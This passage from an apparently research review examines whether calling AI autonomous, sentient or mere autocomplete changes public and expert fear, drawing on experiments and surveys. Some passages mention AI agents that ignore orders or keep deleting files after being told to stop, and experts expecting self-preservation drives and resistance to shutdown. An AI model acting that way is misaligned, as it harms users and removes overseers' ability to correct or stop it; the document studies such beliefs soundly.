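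Participants rated Corion's autonomy at an average of 74.7 out of 100 after reading the first, autonomous version and 11.6 after reading the second, an effect size of 3.20. A random reader of the autonomous version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other about 99 times in 100. Participants also rated how harmful AI is in general, using statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". The autonomous version raised the average concern by about half a point on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.28, so a random reader of that version would express more concern than a random reader of the other about 58 times in 100.

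Support for banning advanced forms of AI did not reliably change. Participants who expected more harm were also more likely to support bans, with a correlation of 0.51. If the extra concern had carried over to bans at that rate, support would have risen by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed rise was 0.12, close to that estimate but far too small for an experiment with 254 people to distinguish from chance.

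The table gives the effects on perceived harm and support for bans in all four experiments, in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are derived from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Trait described | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | No reliable change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | No reliable change |
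| 3 | 741 | Sentience | No reliable change | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | No reliable change |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | No reliable change | No reliable change |

In Experiment 2, Corion either felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze or felt nothing. The version with feelings made people expect more harm from AI, but it also raised their ratings of Corion's autonomy by about 37 points, although it did not describe Corion as independent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people found a machine with feelings threatening because they assumed it would also be autonomous. Experiments 3 and 4 fit this explanation. Each participant read about one of four combinations of the two traits, and sentience no longer had a reliable effect on perceived harm. The explanation may be incomplete, however, because at the rate found in Experiment 1, 37 points of autonomy would account for only about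 half of the 0.32 increase in expected harm. Public discussion of AI had also changed by Experiment 3, which took place after ChatGPT came out.

Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, so the second link probably exists. But the estimate shrank as the samples grew, which often happens when a small first study overestimates an effect. Experiment 4 also dropped the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, which may have weakened the effect. The margins of error overlap enough that a single effect of about 0.16, the average weighted by sample size, could explain all three results.

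The paper's pooled analysis gives much larger averages, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages combine seven outcomes, including the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience, which the texts had described directly, so they don't measure the effect on fear.

### How much could a description change fear?

No one expects the phrase "just autocomplete" to move perceived autonomy by 63 points, as the two versions of Corion did. Suppose it lowers perceived autonomy by 10 points. If fear changes in a straight line with perceived autonomy, Experiment 1 implies:

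- Change in fear per point: 0.28 / 63.2 = 0.0044 standard deviations
- Change in fear for 10 points: 0.044 standard deviations
- People needed per group: 2 × (2.80 / 0.044)² ≈ 8,000

The last line again assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. It is optimistic because it uses the largest of the three estimates. The table also has a column for the weighted average of 0.16, assuming the texts in Experiments 3 and 4 also moved perceived autonomy by 63 points.

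| Change in perceived autonomy | People per group, from Experiment 1 | People per group, from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8,000 | 23,000 |
| 30 points | 890 | 2,600 |
| 63 points | 200 | 580 |

Ten points is a high estimate for the effect of a plain explanation. The machine video in Chen's experiment lowered the average rating of language models' mental capacities by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100, which may have been due to chance. An outright denial might lower ratings more, since children who heard what the robot Nao lacked gave ratings that were lower by an eighth to a half of the scale, depending on the question.

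Hou's comparison of wordings could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Turning Corion from a switched-off calculator into something that chooses its own goals changed perceived harm by less than that. An experiment the size of Hou's would therefore probably produce a null result on wording even if every link in the chain were real.

The projection could be wrong because it assumes a straight line, and Experiment 1 provides only two points, at about 12 and 75. Fear might instead rise sharply when people conclude that a machine can refuse an order, and hardly change otherwise. A description that reversed that conclusion would then reduce fear much more than the average slope implies, while one that moved people from 40 to 30 might not reduce it at all.

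The projection also assumes that perceived autonomy caused the extra fear. But the text about autonomy also raised ratings of Corion's mind in general (d = 1.47) and of its capacity to feel (d = 1.30). If some of the fear came from those beliefs, autonomy alone accounts for less than 0.28. On the other hand, people who call a model a parrot usually mean that it lacks understanding as well as goals. The phrase could therefore affect fear in several ways, and the slope for autonomy would measure only one of them.

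Corion is also a rather unthreatening example. It uses its freedom to read about the weather. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home, which invites sympathy. A real AI agent may be able to delete files or send messages in its user's name, and a user who has watched one do so has more reason for concern than someone who has read a paragraph about an imaginary assistant. The questions about harm concerned AI in general, so participants also had to generalize from Corion to other AI. For these reasons, the link between perceived autonomy and perceived danger could be stronger for real systems. But people may also worry less about a real product's autonomy when it saves them work.

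### Robots that ignore orders

Earlier research on robots supports the idea that the kind of autonomy matters. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. Some participants learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety, and human identity and distinctiveness. They were also more opposed to robotics research, whereas Corion's autonomy did not reliably increase support for bans.

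Part of the contrast may come from the questions. Opposing robotics research is an obvious response to a worrying robot, but one question in the Corion experiments was about banning "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an assistant that reads about wind. Złotowski and colleagues also described a more alarming kind of autonomy. Their robots could disobey people, which is much closer to what people mean by losing control than Corion acting without being asked.

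A little initiative can make a robot more appealing. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, asked 163 German students to imagine coming home to a social robot called VIVA. The less autonomous version waited to be called by name and played music on request, while the more autonomous version noticed its owner's nod, offered a greeting and suggested music. Students liked the more autonomous version better (5.18 against 4.76 on a seven-point scale) and did not list more negative thoughts about it.

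This is weak evidence against a link between autonomy and fear, because the descriptions hardly changed how autonomous VIVA seemed. The ratings were 4.55 and 4.18 out of 7, a difference of about 6 points on Corion's scale. If perceived harm rose with autonomy at the rate found in Experiment 1, that difference would raise it by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The students' comments are more informative. Of 576 negative comments, 143 were about privacy or data security, and only 22 fell into a category that included the "danger of becoming autonomous". Another 81 were about people losing their own autonomy, for example by depending on the robot.

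Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an earlier study by Kim and McGill found that humanlike technology seemed riskier to some people and less risky to others. *Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021) reports that individuals can be conflicted too, with American and Chinese participants having more mixed feelings about robots with greater mental abilities. Someone who sees a capable robot as both a better ally and a worse enemy may give it the same overall rating as a robot they find dull.

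### Agents that people use

Experiments with working AI agents have measured more immediate worries than loss of control. In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either in a weekly work meeting or while planning a family trip. Participants had supplied real personal information beforehand. One version asked for approval before sending each message, another sent everything automatically, and a third asked only when a message seemed to contain sensitive information.

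When the agent used personal information without considering what its user wanted kept private, people worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less. These reactions were weaker with the third version than with the one that needed approval every time. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the third version made people feel more in control. If so, worry depends partly on whether people expect they can intervene when it matters, and an agent can become more autonomous without weakening that expectation. The result only covers how strongly people reacted to the use of their personal information, so it does not show which version worried them most overall.

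In *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people about AI applications they already used. People who considered an application more autonomous felt it threatened their freedom more, but they also found it better suited to them personally, and this canceled out the damage to their attitudes toward it. The survey cannot show whether seeing an application as autonomous made people feel threatened, since people who already resented it may have described it as acting on its own.

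*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) found similarly mixed attitudes towards OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. Perceived intelligence was associated with favorable attitudes, while perceived risk, privacy concerns and the difficulty of seeing how its algorithms work were associated with distrust. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) tested reactions to unrequested help from ChatGPT, but the threat it measured was to people's confidence in their own competence, which someone could feel strongly while still thinking AI perfectly controllable.

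### Is a mindless machine more frightening?

Describing a machine as mindless could also increase fear. People can't plead with a machine that understands nothing or hope for mercy from one that feels nothing, yet it may still be able to act. Bender's account of agents as text extruders that take "random actions" could alarm a listener for this reason. If a deflationary description made a model seem less purposeful but also impossible to reason with, the two effects might cancel out in an experiment that measured only overall fear.

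The Corion experiments partly test whether a lack of feeling makes an independent machine more frightening. The autonomous Corion without feelings did not cause the most concern, although it should have if a lack of feeling had this effect. In Experiment 3, only the group that read about a Corion with both autonomy and feelings expected reliably more harm than the group that read about a Corion with neither. In Experiment 4, no two of the four groups differed reliably. Neither experiment showed any sign that the effect of autonomy depended on whether Corion could feel. With 1,451 participants, Experiment 4 would probably have detected an effect of sentience as large as 0.15 standard deviations in either direction.

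Giving Corion feelings increased support for bans in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3, and made no difference in Experiment 4. The reduction in Experiment 3 fits the rival idea, but gives it little support because the other two experiments did not find the same effect.

Research on robots mostly suggests that more humanlike ones seem more dangerous. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, showed students pictures of robots and asked how much damage each kind could do to people and their identity. In the first of three studies, the average was 4.12 out of 7 for androids that were hard to tell from people, 2.56 for robots with a face and limbs, and 2.02 for plainly mechanical ones. In later studies, robots that seemed more able to think or feel also seemed more damaging. However, one of the questions about damage was whether a robot could harm relations between people, which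 a convincing android seems especially likely to do. People might rate a mechanical robot low on that question and still be terrified of it if it would not stop.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* notes that people already consider machines incapable of feeling, so they may also find unfeeling machines unremarkable. If so, telling them that a chatbot feels nothing would do little to raise or lower their fear. Agency does not always make people suspicious, either. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* found that a bot's apparent agency affected how much people trusted it in a game, while its apparent capacity to feel affected how generously they treated it.

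None of these experiments quite tests the fear of something that cannot be reasoned with. Corion's sentience consisted of moods and sensations, such as enjoying a breeze, which are not evidence that it cared about anybody. A closer test would describe an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop. Some participants would read that the agent understood the request but preferred its own plan, and others that it did not understand what the user wanted. The damage would be the same in both versions, so any difference in fear would come from what people believed about the agent's mind.

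## Do experts who think models understand language expect more risk?

Experts who think language models can understand language do not seem to expect much more risk from AI than experts who deny it. The risk they expect seems to depend more on whether they believe AI systems will have goals and whether people could switch them off, although the evidence for this comes from a small sample. Unlike the people who read about Corion, who knew only what a short text had told them, AI researchers already know how next-token prediction works, so their disagreements must have other sources.

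### A survey from before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Its 327 respondents had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and they made up about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, at 58 percent of respondents compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. More than three-quarters of respondents followed the field on Twitter.

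For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| A model also trained on images or other data could do so | 67% | 60% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% | 57% |
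| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The first statement was about any possible model, given enough data and computing power, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. The survey also deliberately left "understand" undefined. The field was evenly split on the statement, and agreeing with it comes close to rejecting the principle behind Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment.

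People who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation between belief in understanding and worry about catastrophe must have been weaker, between about −0.28 and 0.28. The paper shows the complete set of correlations only as a colored grid, without numbers, but this pair is missing from a table of the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. The catastrophe question does not appear in the table at all, so no belief from another part of the survey predicted it strongly.

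A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8 percent of the variation, but it could still mean a large difference between the two camps. If we reduce the answers to yes or no, the share of people who find catastrophe plausible, among those who think a model could understand language, is:

0.36 + ρ × √(0.36 × 0.64 × 0.49 / 0.51)

Here ρ is the correlation, 0.36 and 0.64 are the shares who did and did not find catastrophe plausible, and 0.51 and 0.49 are the shares on each side of the question about understanding.

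| If the correlation were | Find catastrophe plausible, among those who say a model could understand | Among those who deny it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 23% | 50% |
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.11 (the smallest this survey could tell from chance) | 41% | 31% |
| 0.28 | 49% | 22% |

These percentages are approximate, because the paper's correlations use the full scale from "disagree" to "agree". They show that the missing entry rules out a strong link but not a moderate one in either direction. In the version published a year later, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) describe all their correlations as "weak to moderate" and warn against sorting researchers into distinct groups.

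### Pessimists who expect a catastrophe

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find groups of answers that tend to vary together, and gave the groups informal names. Belief that a text-only model could understand language contributed most to "Scaling Maximalism", the view that building ever larger models is a promising approach. Belief in a possible catastrophe was among the five largest contributors to a second group, "Deep Learning Pessimism". People who scored high on this second group also tended to think that research on explaining models was on the wrong track, that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, and that the field would not do the world much good. This pattern accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variation in the survey, so it describes few individuals well.

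People with a low opinion of the science can consistently think it could cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war, because the statement about catastrophe does not require a capable machine. Some respondents called the idea ridiculous because nobody would give an AI the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by an AI used as one minor warning indicator could be enough at a tense moment between nuclear powers. In that case, a system that understands less is more dangerous, so someone who thinks language models are parrots has good reason to agree with the statement.

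Other comments show that the 36 percent could mean many different things. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and would have agreed with a milder statement. Some, like Bender, rejected the premise that AI makes "decisions", since people choose the data, the design and where to use the system. "Plausible" can also mean anything from barely possible to likely. Among respondents who expected NLP to benefit the world, 32 percent still found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 percent of those who did not expect it to.

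### Tools or agents?

Three years later, Field (2025) asked about goals directly in a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

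Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own, thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AIs without anyone intending it, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field's diagram of the clusters shows only correlations of at least 0.25.

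Overall, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals. Forty-three percent said catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since the last two figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The clusters are therefore tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either.

The table gives average agreement by profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

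| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
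| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that the column describes only seven respondents. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, so they may share views that safety researchers elsewhere do not hold.

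Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the theory that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew it fairly well, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. People who knew the idea better also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

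The data can't show that familiarity with AI safety makes experts more concerned. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so concern could just as easily lead to familiarity. The few safety researchers could also account for most of the correlation. Suppose they make up one respondent in twelve, score two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and score 1.7 points lower on whether risks are overstated. If both standard deviations are about 1.2, these differences alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. The two-point gap and the standard deviation for familiarity are assumptions. Field does not report the correlation without the safety researchers.

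An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether reading affects concern. Each participant read either a discussion of AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, although having ratings from before and after the reading would help somewhat. A short passage would therefore have needed a large effect to produce a clear result.

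### Practitioners and the public

More recent surveys mostly compare experts with everyone else. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) collected answers in 2025 from 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public, mainly in Europe. On five-point scales, where higher numbers mean a more confident "yes" or a more positive effect, the averages were:

| Question (shortened) | Practitioners | Public |
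|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 |
| Is AI capable of being creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 |
| How does AI affect society now? | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| How will it affect society in the long term? | 2.57 | 1.77 |

Practitioners attributed more of a mind to AI than the public did, but fewer of them thought its current effect on society was negative (46 percent, compared with 83 percent of the public). If seeing a mind in AI were the main cause of concern about it, practitioners should have been more worried than the public.

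But a comparison of groups is weak evidence about individuals. The practitioners who think AI can think might well be the most worried practitioners, even if practitioners as a whole worry less because they earn their living from AI or see more of its uses. Loakman and Lin do not report how the two answers were correlated within each group. They also asked about thinking and consciousness in a single question, so someone who believes that models reason but feel nothing had no good way to answer. An unfavorable view of AI's effect on society is also different from fear of catastrophe. Their respondents' most common complaint was about the reliability of information, which a system without goals can damage.

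A larger German study found a similar gap between experts and the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios, drawn from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Experts generally rated the developments as more likely than the public did, but also as less risky and more beneficial. Expecting AI to become very capable apparently does not make experts as a group more fearful than the public.

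None of these newer surveys reports whether the experts who think models understand language also expect a catastrophe. The 2022 survey still seems to be the best evidence on that question, although the models its respondents had in mind are long out of date.

How much concern experts report depends heavily on the question. A poll by University College London reached more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought the reverse. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and presents this as a correction to media hype. But a researcher can worry most about false information and still think that extinction is a serious possibility.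 In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and about half of them answered a question on the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the average 16.2 percent. Many people would find a 5 percent chance of such an outcome alarming even if other worries seemed more pressing.

### Understanding, goals or the off switch?

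Goals probably matter more than understanding to experts' estimates of risk, but the numbers alone do not establish this. Michael and colleagues asked about understanding, Field asked about goals, and neither asked about both. The correlations, at least 0.25 in one survey and at most 0.28 in the other, could even be the same size. With 111 respondents, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.42.

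An expert's view of whether models understand language does not by itself determine how much risk they should expect. An expert who thinks models understand nothing can still expect a catastrophe from an unreliable warning system or from people who use AI as a weapon, while one who thinks models understand a great deal still needs a reason to expect them to act against people. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant answered that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have one without the other, and added that language models have no motivations of their own. For that participant, even a large improvement in understanding would not make a model dangerous in the way an agent might be.

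Another of Field's results suggests that seeing a mind in AI does not by itself make experts afraid. Fifty-seven percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that we should care about, but this belief was barely related to the others. Similarly, Corion's ability to feel had no reliable effect on fear in the two largest experiments.

Beliefs about AI's goals may not be the most important ones either. Field's safety researchers and academics differed by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge and by half a point on whether future AIs will be tools, but by more than a point and a half on whether we can always turn an AI off. Many academics apparently expect an advanced AI to resist being switched off but also expect people to succeed in switching it off. If so, the disagreement is largely about how capable the AI will be compared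 with the people and institutions trying to stop it.

Part of this pattern comes from the wording. "We can always just turn off our AIs" is almost a statement that the risk is low, so we would expect people who agree with it to think that risks are overstated. The statement about tools without goals is less directly about risk, and the 2022 survey's statement about understanding is even less so. Beliefs that are closer in meaning to a view about risk will correlate with it more strongly, even if they did not cause anyone to hold it.

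An expert who hears models called "just autocomplete" and concludes only that they lack understanding would therefore have little reason to revise an estimate of risk. To revise it, the expert would need to believe that agents built from these models won't pursue goals, or that people could easily stop them, and the fact that models predict the next token is poor evidence for either.

### What else could explain the correlations?

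Timelines are the most obvious alternative explanation. Someone who expects AGI soon is likely to be impressed by current models and to think that a catastrophe could happen this century. Belief that models understand language and fear of catastrophe would then rise together even if neither influenced the other. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 percent chance or better of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 percent or less. People with such different expectations would probably disagree about risk whatever they thought about models' understanding.

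Distrust of the AI industry could work in the opposite direction. In the 2022 survey, respondents who denied that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to say that the field focuses too much on scale, and respondents who said this were more likely to think private companies have too much influence. A researcher who distrusts these companies may both reject their claims about understanding and expect their products to do terrible harm. Politics may contribute, since attitudes to corporations and carbon emissions often follow political lines, but neither Field nor Michael and colleagues asked about politics.

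These two influences could nearly cancel out. In the survey, belief that models understand language had a correlation of 0.42 with belief in progress towards AGI and −0.35 with concern about scale. Suppose each of those views had a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure) with expecting a catastrophe. If the two influences were independent, they would contribute 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.17 and −0.35 × 0.4 = −0.14, for a total of only 0.03. A correlation near zero would therefore not mean that researchers' views of language models are irrelevant to their fears.

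Views also differ by region, gender and type of work. In the 2022 survey, 61 percent of respondents in the United States but only 31 percent in Europe thought a text-only model could understand language. Women were less likely than men to think so (37 against 58 percent) but more likely than respondents overall to find a catastrophe plausible (46 against 36 percent). This gender difference lowers the correlation between the two views by only about 0.02, because most of the disagreement is among people of the same gender. Field found that people who fit the "agent" cluster were less likely to work in engineering, so their views may partly reflect what they work on.

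Who is surveyed can matter more than all of these influences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the extinction question to survey people at a Harvard event on the subject. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Slight changes to the wording and answer options, along with advances in AI, may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are also unusually likely to be worried about it. If a survey recruits some of its experts through safety programs and the rest from conferences, any belief that is common in the safety programs will appear to go with fear of AI, even if the belief is unrelated to that fear.

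## What does the public think a language model is, and does that predict its fears?

When Americans choose among explanations of how a chatbot answers, only about a quarter say it guesses the next words. The largest group thinks it looks up the answer in a database. Researchers who measured both such beliefs and fear have rarely reported how the two are related, so little is known about whether the beliefs predict fear.

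### Lookup, script or prediction?

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis on Punya Mishra's website, reports the answers from their published data. The last column of the table below adds what each answer would suggest about accuracy.

| What the AI is doing | Share | Would this make its answers reliable? |
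|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Yes, if the database is correct |
| Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Not necessarily |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Yes, if the script's authors foresaw the question |
| Passing on what a person writes in the background | 6% | As reliable as that person |

Random guessing among four answers would give each 25 percent, so some of the 28 percent who correctly chose prediction may have been guessing. Among regular users, 27 percent chose prediction and 44 percent chose the database, which suggests that people don't learn how a chatbot works by using one.

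The database answer is even more deflationary than "autocomplete", because a program that fetches stored answers does less than one that composes new sentences. But people who believe it also have a reason to trust what a chatbot tells them. Only 51 percent of those polled knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up, and users were slightly less likely to know this than non-users (49 against 52 percent). Some people who didn't know the word may still have known that chatbots make mistakes.

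### The public's own metaphors

Far fewer people mention looking things up when they describe AI in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about a thousand people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, in all but four months. After removing invalid answers, including 276 that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, they sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 types using software and discussion.

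The most common types were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Search engines and libraries together made up 14 percent, less than a third of the share that chose the database in the 2025 poll. Many people may have no firm idea of how a chatbot works and accept the database description when a pollster offers it.

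None of the 20 types is a parrot or autocomplete. The closest type is "mirror", which covers anything that reflects or imitates people. It accounted for 4 percent of the metaphors and became less common over time. One participant gave the full deflationary description, "a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding", but such answers were too rare to form their own type.

During the study, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like by this test. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent, a score for warmth rose by 41 percent, and a score for competence fell by 8 percent.

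Cheng and colleagues calculated the last two scores by comparing each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with warmth or competence. This method oddly rated "It grinds my gears" as warm, along with the answer from the participant who said that AI has no understanding. Errors like these may average out over thousands of answers, but they make the scores only a rough guide to what any one person thinks.

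The metaphors helped predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor accounted for another 3 percent, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence accounted for 6 percent more. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did, and human-likeness predicted it less well. People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it.

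The relationship between human-likeness and trust varied by group. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while older people and people of color gave more human-like metaphors and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure fear, and the type of metaphor may not reveal it. Among the people who compared AI to an animal, one described training a dog to do tricks, and another described a tame wolf that is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

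### How many people think AI has a mind?

In the main 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,169 American adults, 18.8 percent said that some robots or AIs were already sentient (able to feel happiness or suffering, for example), 42.2 percent said none were, and 39.0 percent were not sure (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025). The answers had not reliably changed since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

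Other surveys have led to headlines saying that *most* people see consciousness in chatbots. In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have") to 100 ("clearly has"). One third chose 1, and the headlines counted the other two thirds as seeing consciousness. When Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question in the summer of 2024, 57 percent chose a number above 1, but the median rating was only 6. Many of these people were declining to rule consciousness out. In the AIMS survey, 58 percent answered "yes" or "not sure", so the two surveys agree better than "one in five" and "most people" suggest.

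Evidence is mixed on whether frequent users attribute more consciousness to AI. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, people in the 2023 study who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues found no reliable link with chatbot use, but they did find one with the use of companion apps such as Replika. The 2024 analysis considered several kinds of AI use together, so the earlier link may have come partly from people who used both chatbots and companion apps. People who already see a mind in software may be more attracted to companion apps.

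Anthis and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much AI has particular mental capacities. In a separate 2023 survey of 1,099 people, they asked the same questions about language models.

| Capacity | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | Language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
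| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

People rated language models lower than AI in general on all four. The definitions they were given may partly explain this. Participants read that robots and AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", but that language models are "algorithms" that recognize, summarize and generate text after training on massive datasets. Mechanistic descriptions of this kind hardly changed ratings in Chen's video experiment. But the AIMS comparison was not an experiment. The samples and dates differed, and people may think that a robot has more of a mind than a text program, whatever the definition says.

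People rated language models higher on having goals than on having feelings. The average ratings were 44.1 for seeking power, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals. Averages near the middle of the scale could mean that people mildly believe models have these traits, that they strongly disagree with one another, or that many had no idea and left the slider near the center.

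### Do people who see a mind worry more?

Perceived harm rose along with perceived mind in the AIMS surveys. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of people who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 percent, and the share who thought it may harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 percent. However, ChatGPT's release and a well-publicized call to pause AI development came between the two surveys. Either could have raised both perceptions without one affecting the other.

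The AIMS figures show that most people who worry about AI don't think it is sentient. Of the adults surveyed, 74.7 percent expected possible harm to future generations and 18.8 percent saw AI as sentient. Even if everyone in the second group also expected harm, that would leave about 56 percent of adults who expected it while answering "no" or "not sure" about sentience. (This figure would be somewhat lower if the percentages leave out people who had no opinion.) Seeing a mind in AI could still add to fear.

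*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Seventy-seven percent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the potential risks, so at least 47 percent were both. Regular users were less likely to worry, with odds 0.35 times those of other people after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics. If we ignore the adjustment, that ratio would be consistent with about 63 percent of regular users and 83 percent of everyone else being worried.

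Knowing that chatbots predict words probably doesn't explain why regular users worry less, since regular users in the American poll were no more likely than others to say that chatbots work this way. They may worry less because they have found the tools useful, or because people who were worried from the start avoided them. Users also don't seem to be calm because they see chatbots as only machines. When Enock and Margetts asked users how human-like their conversations with chatbots felt, 45 percent said slightly, 36 percent moderately and 5 percent completely.

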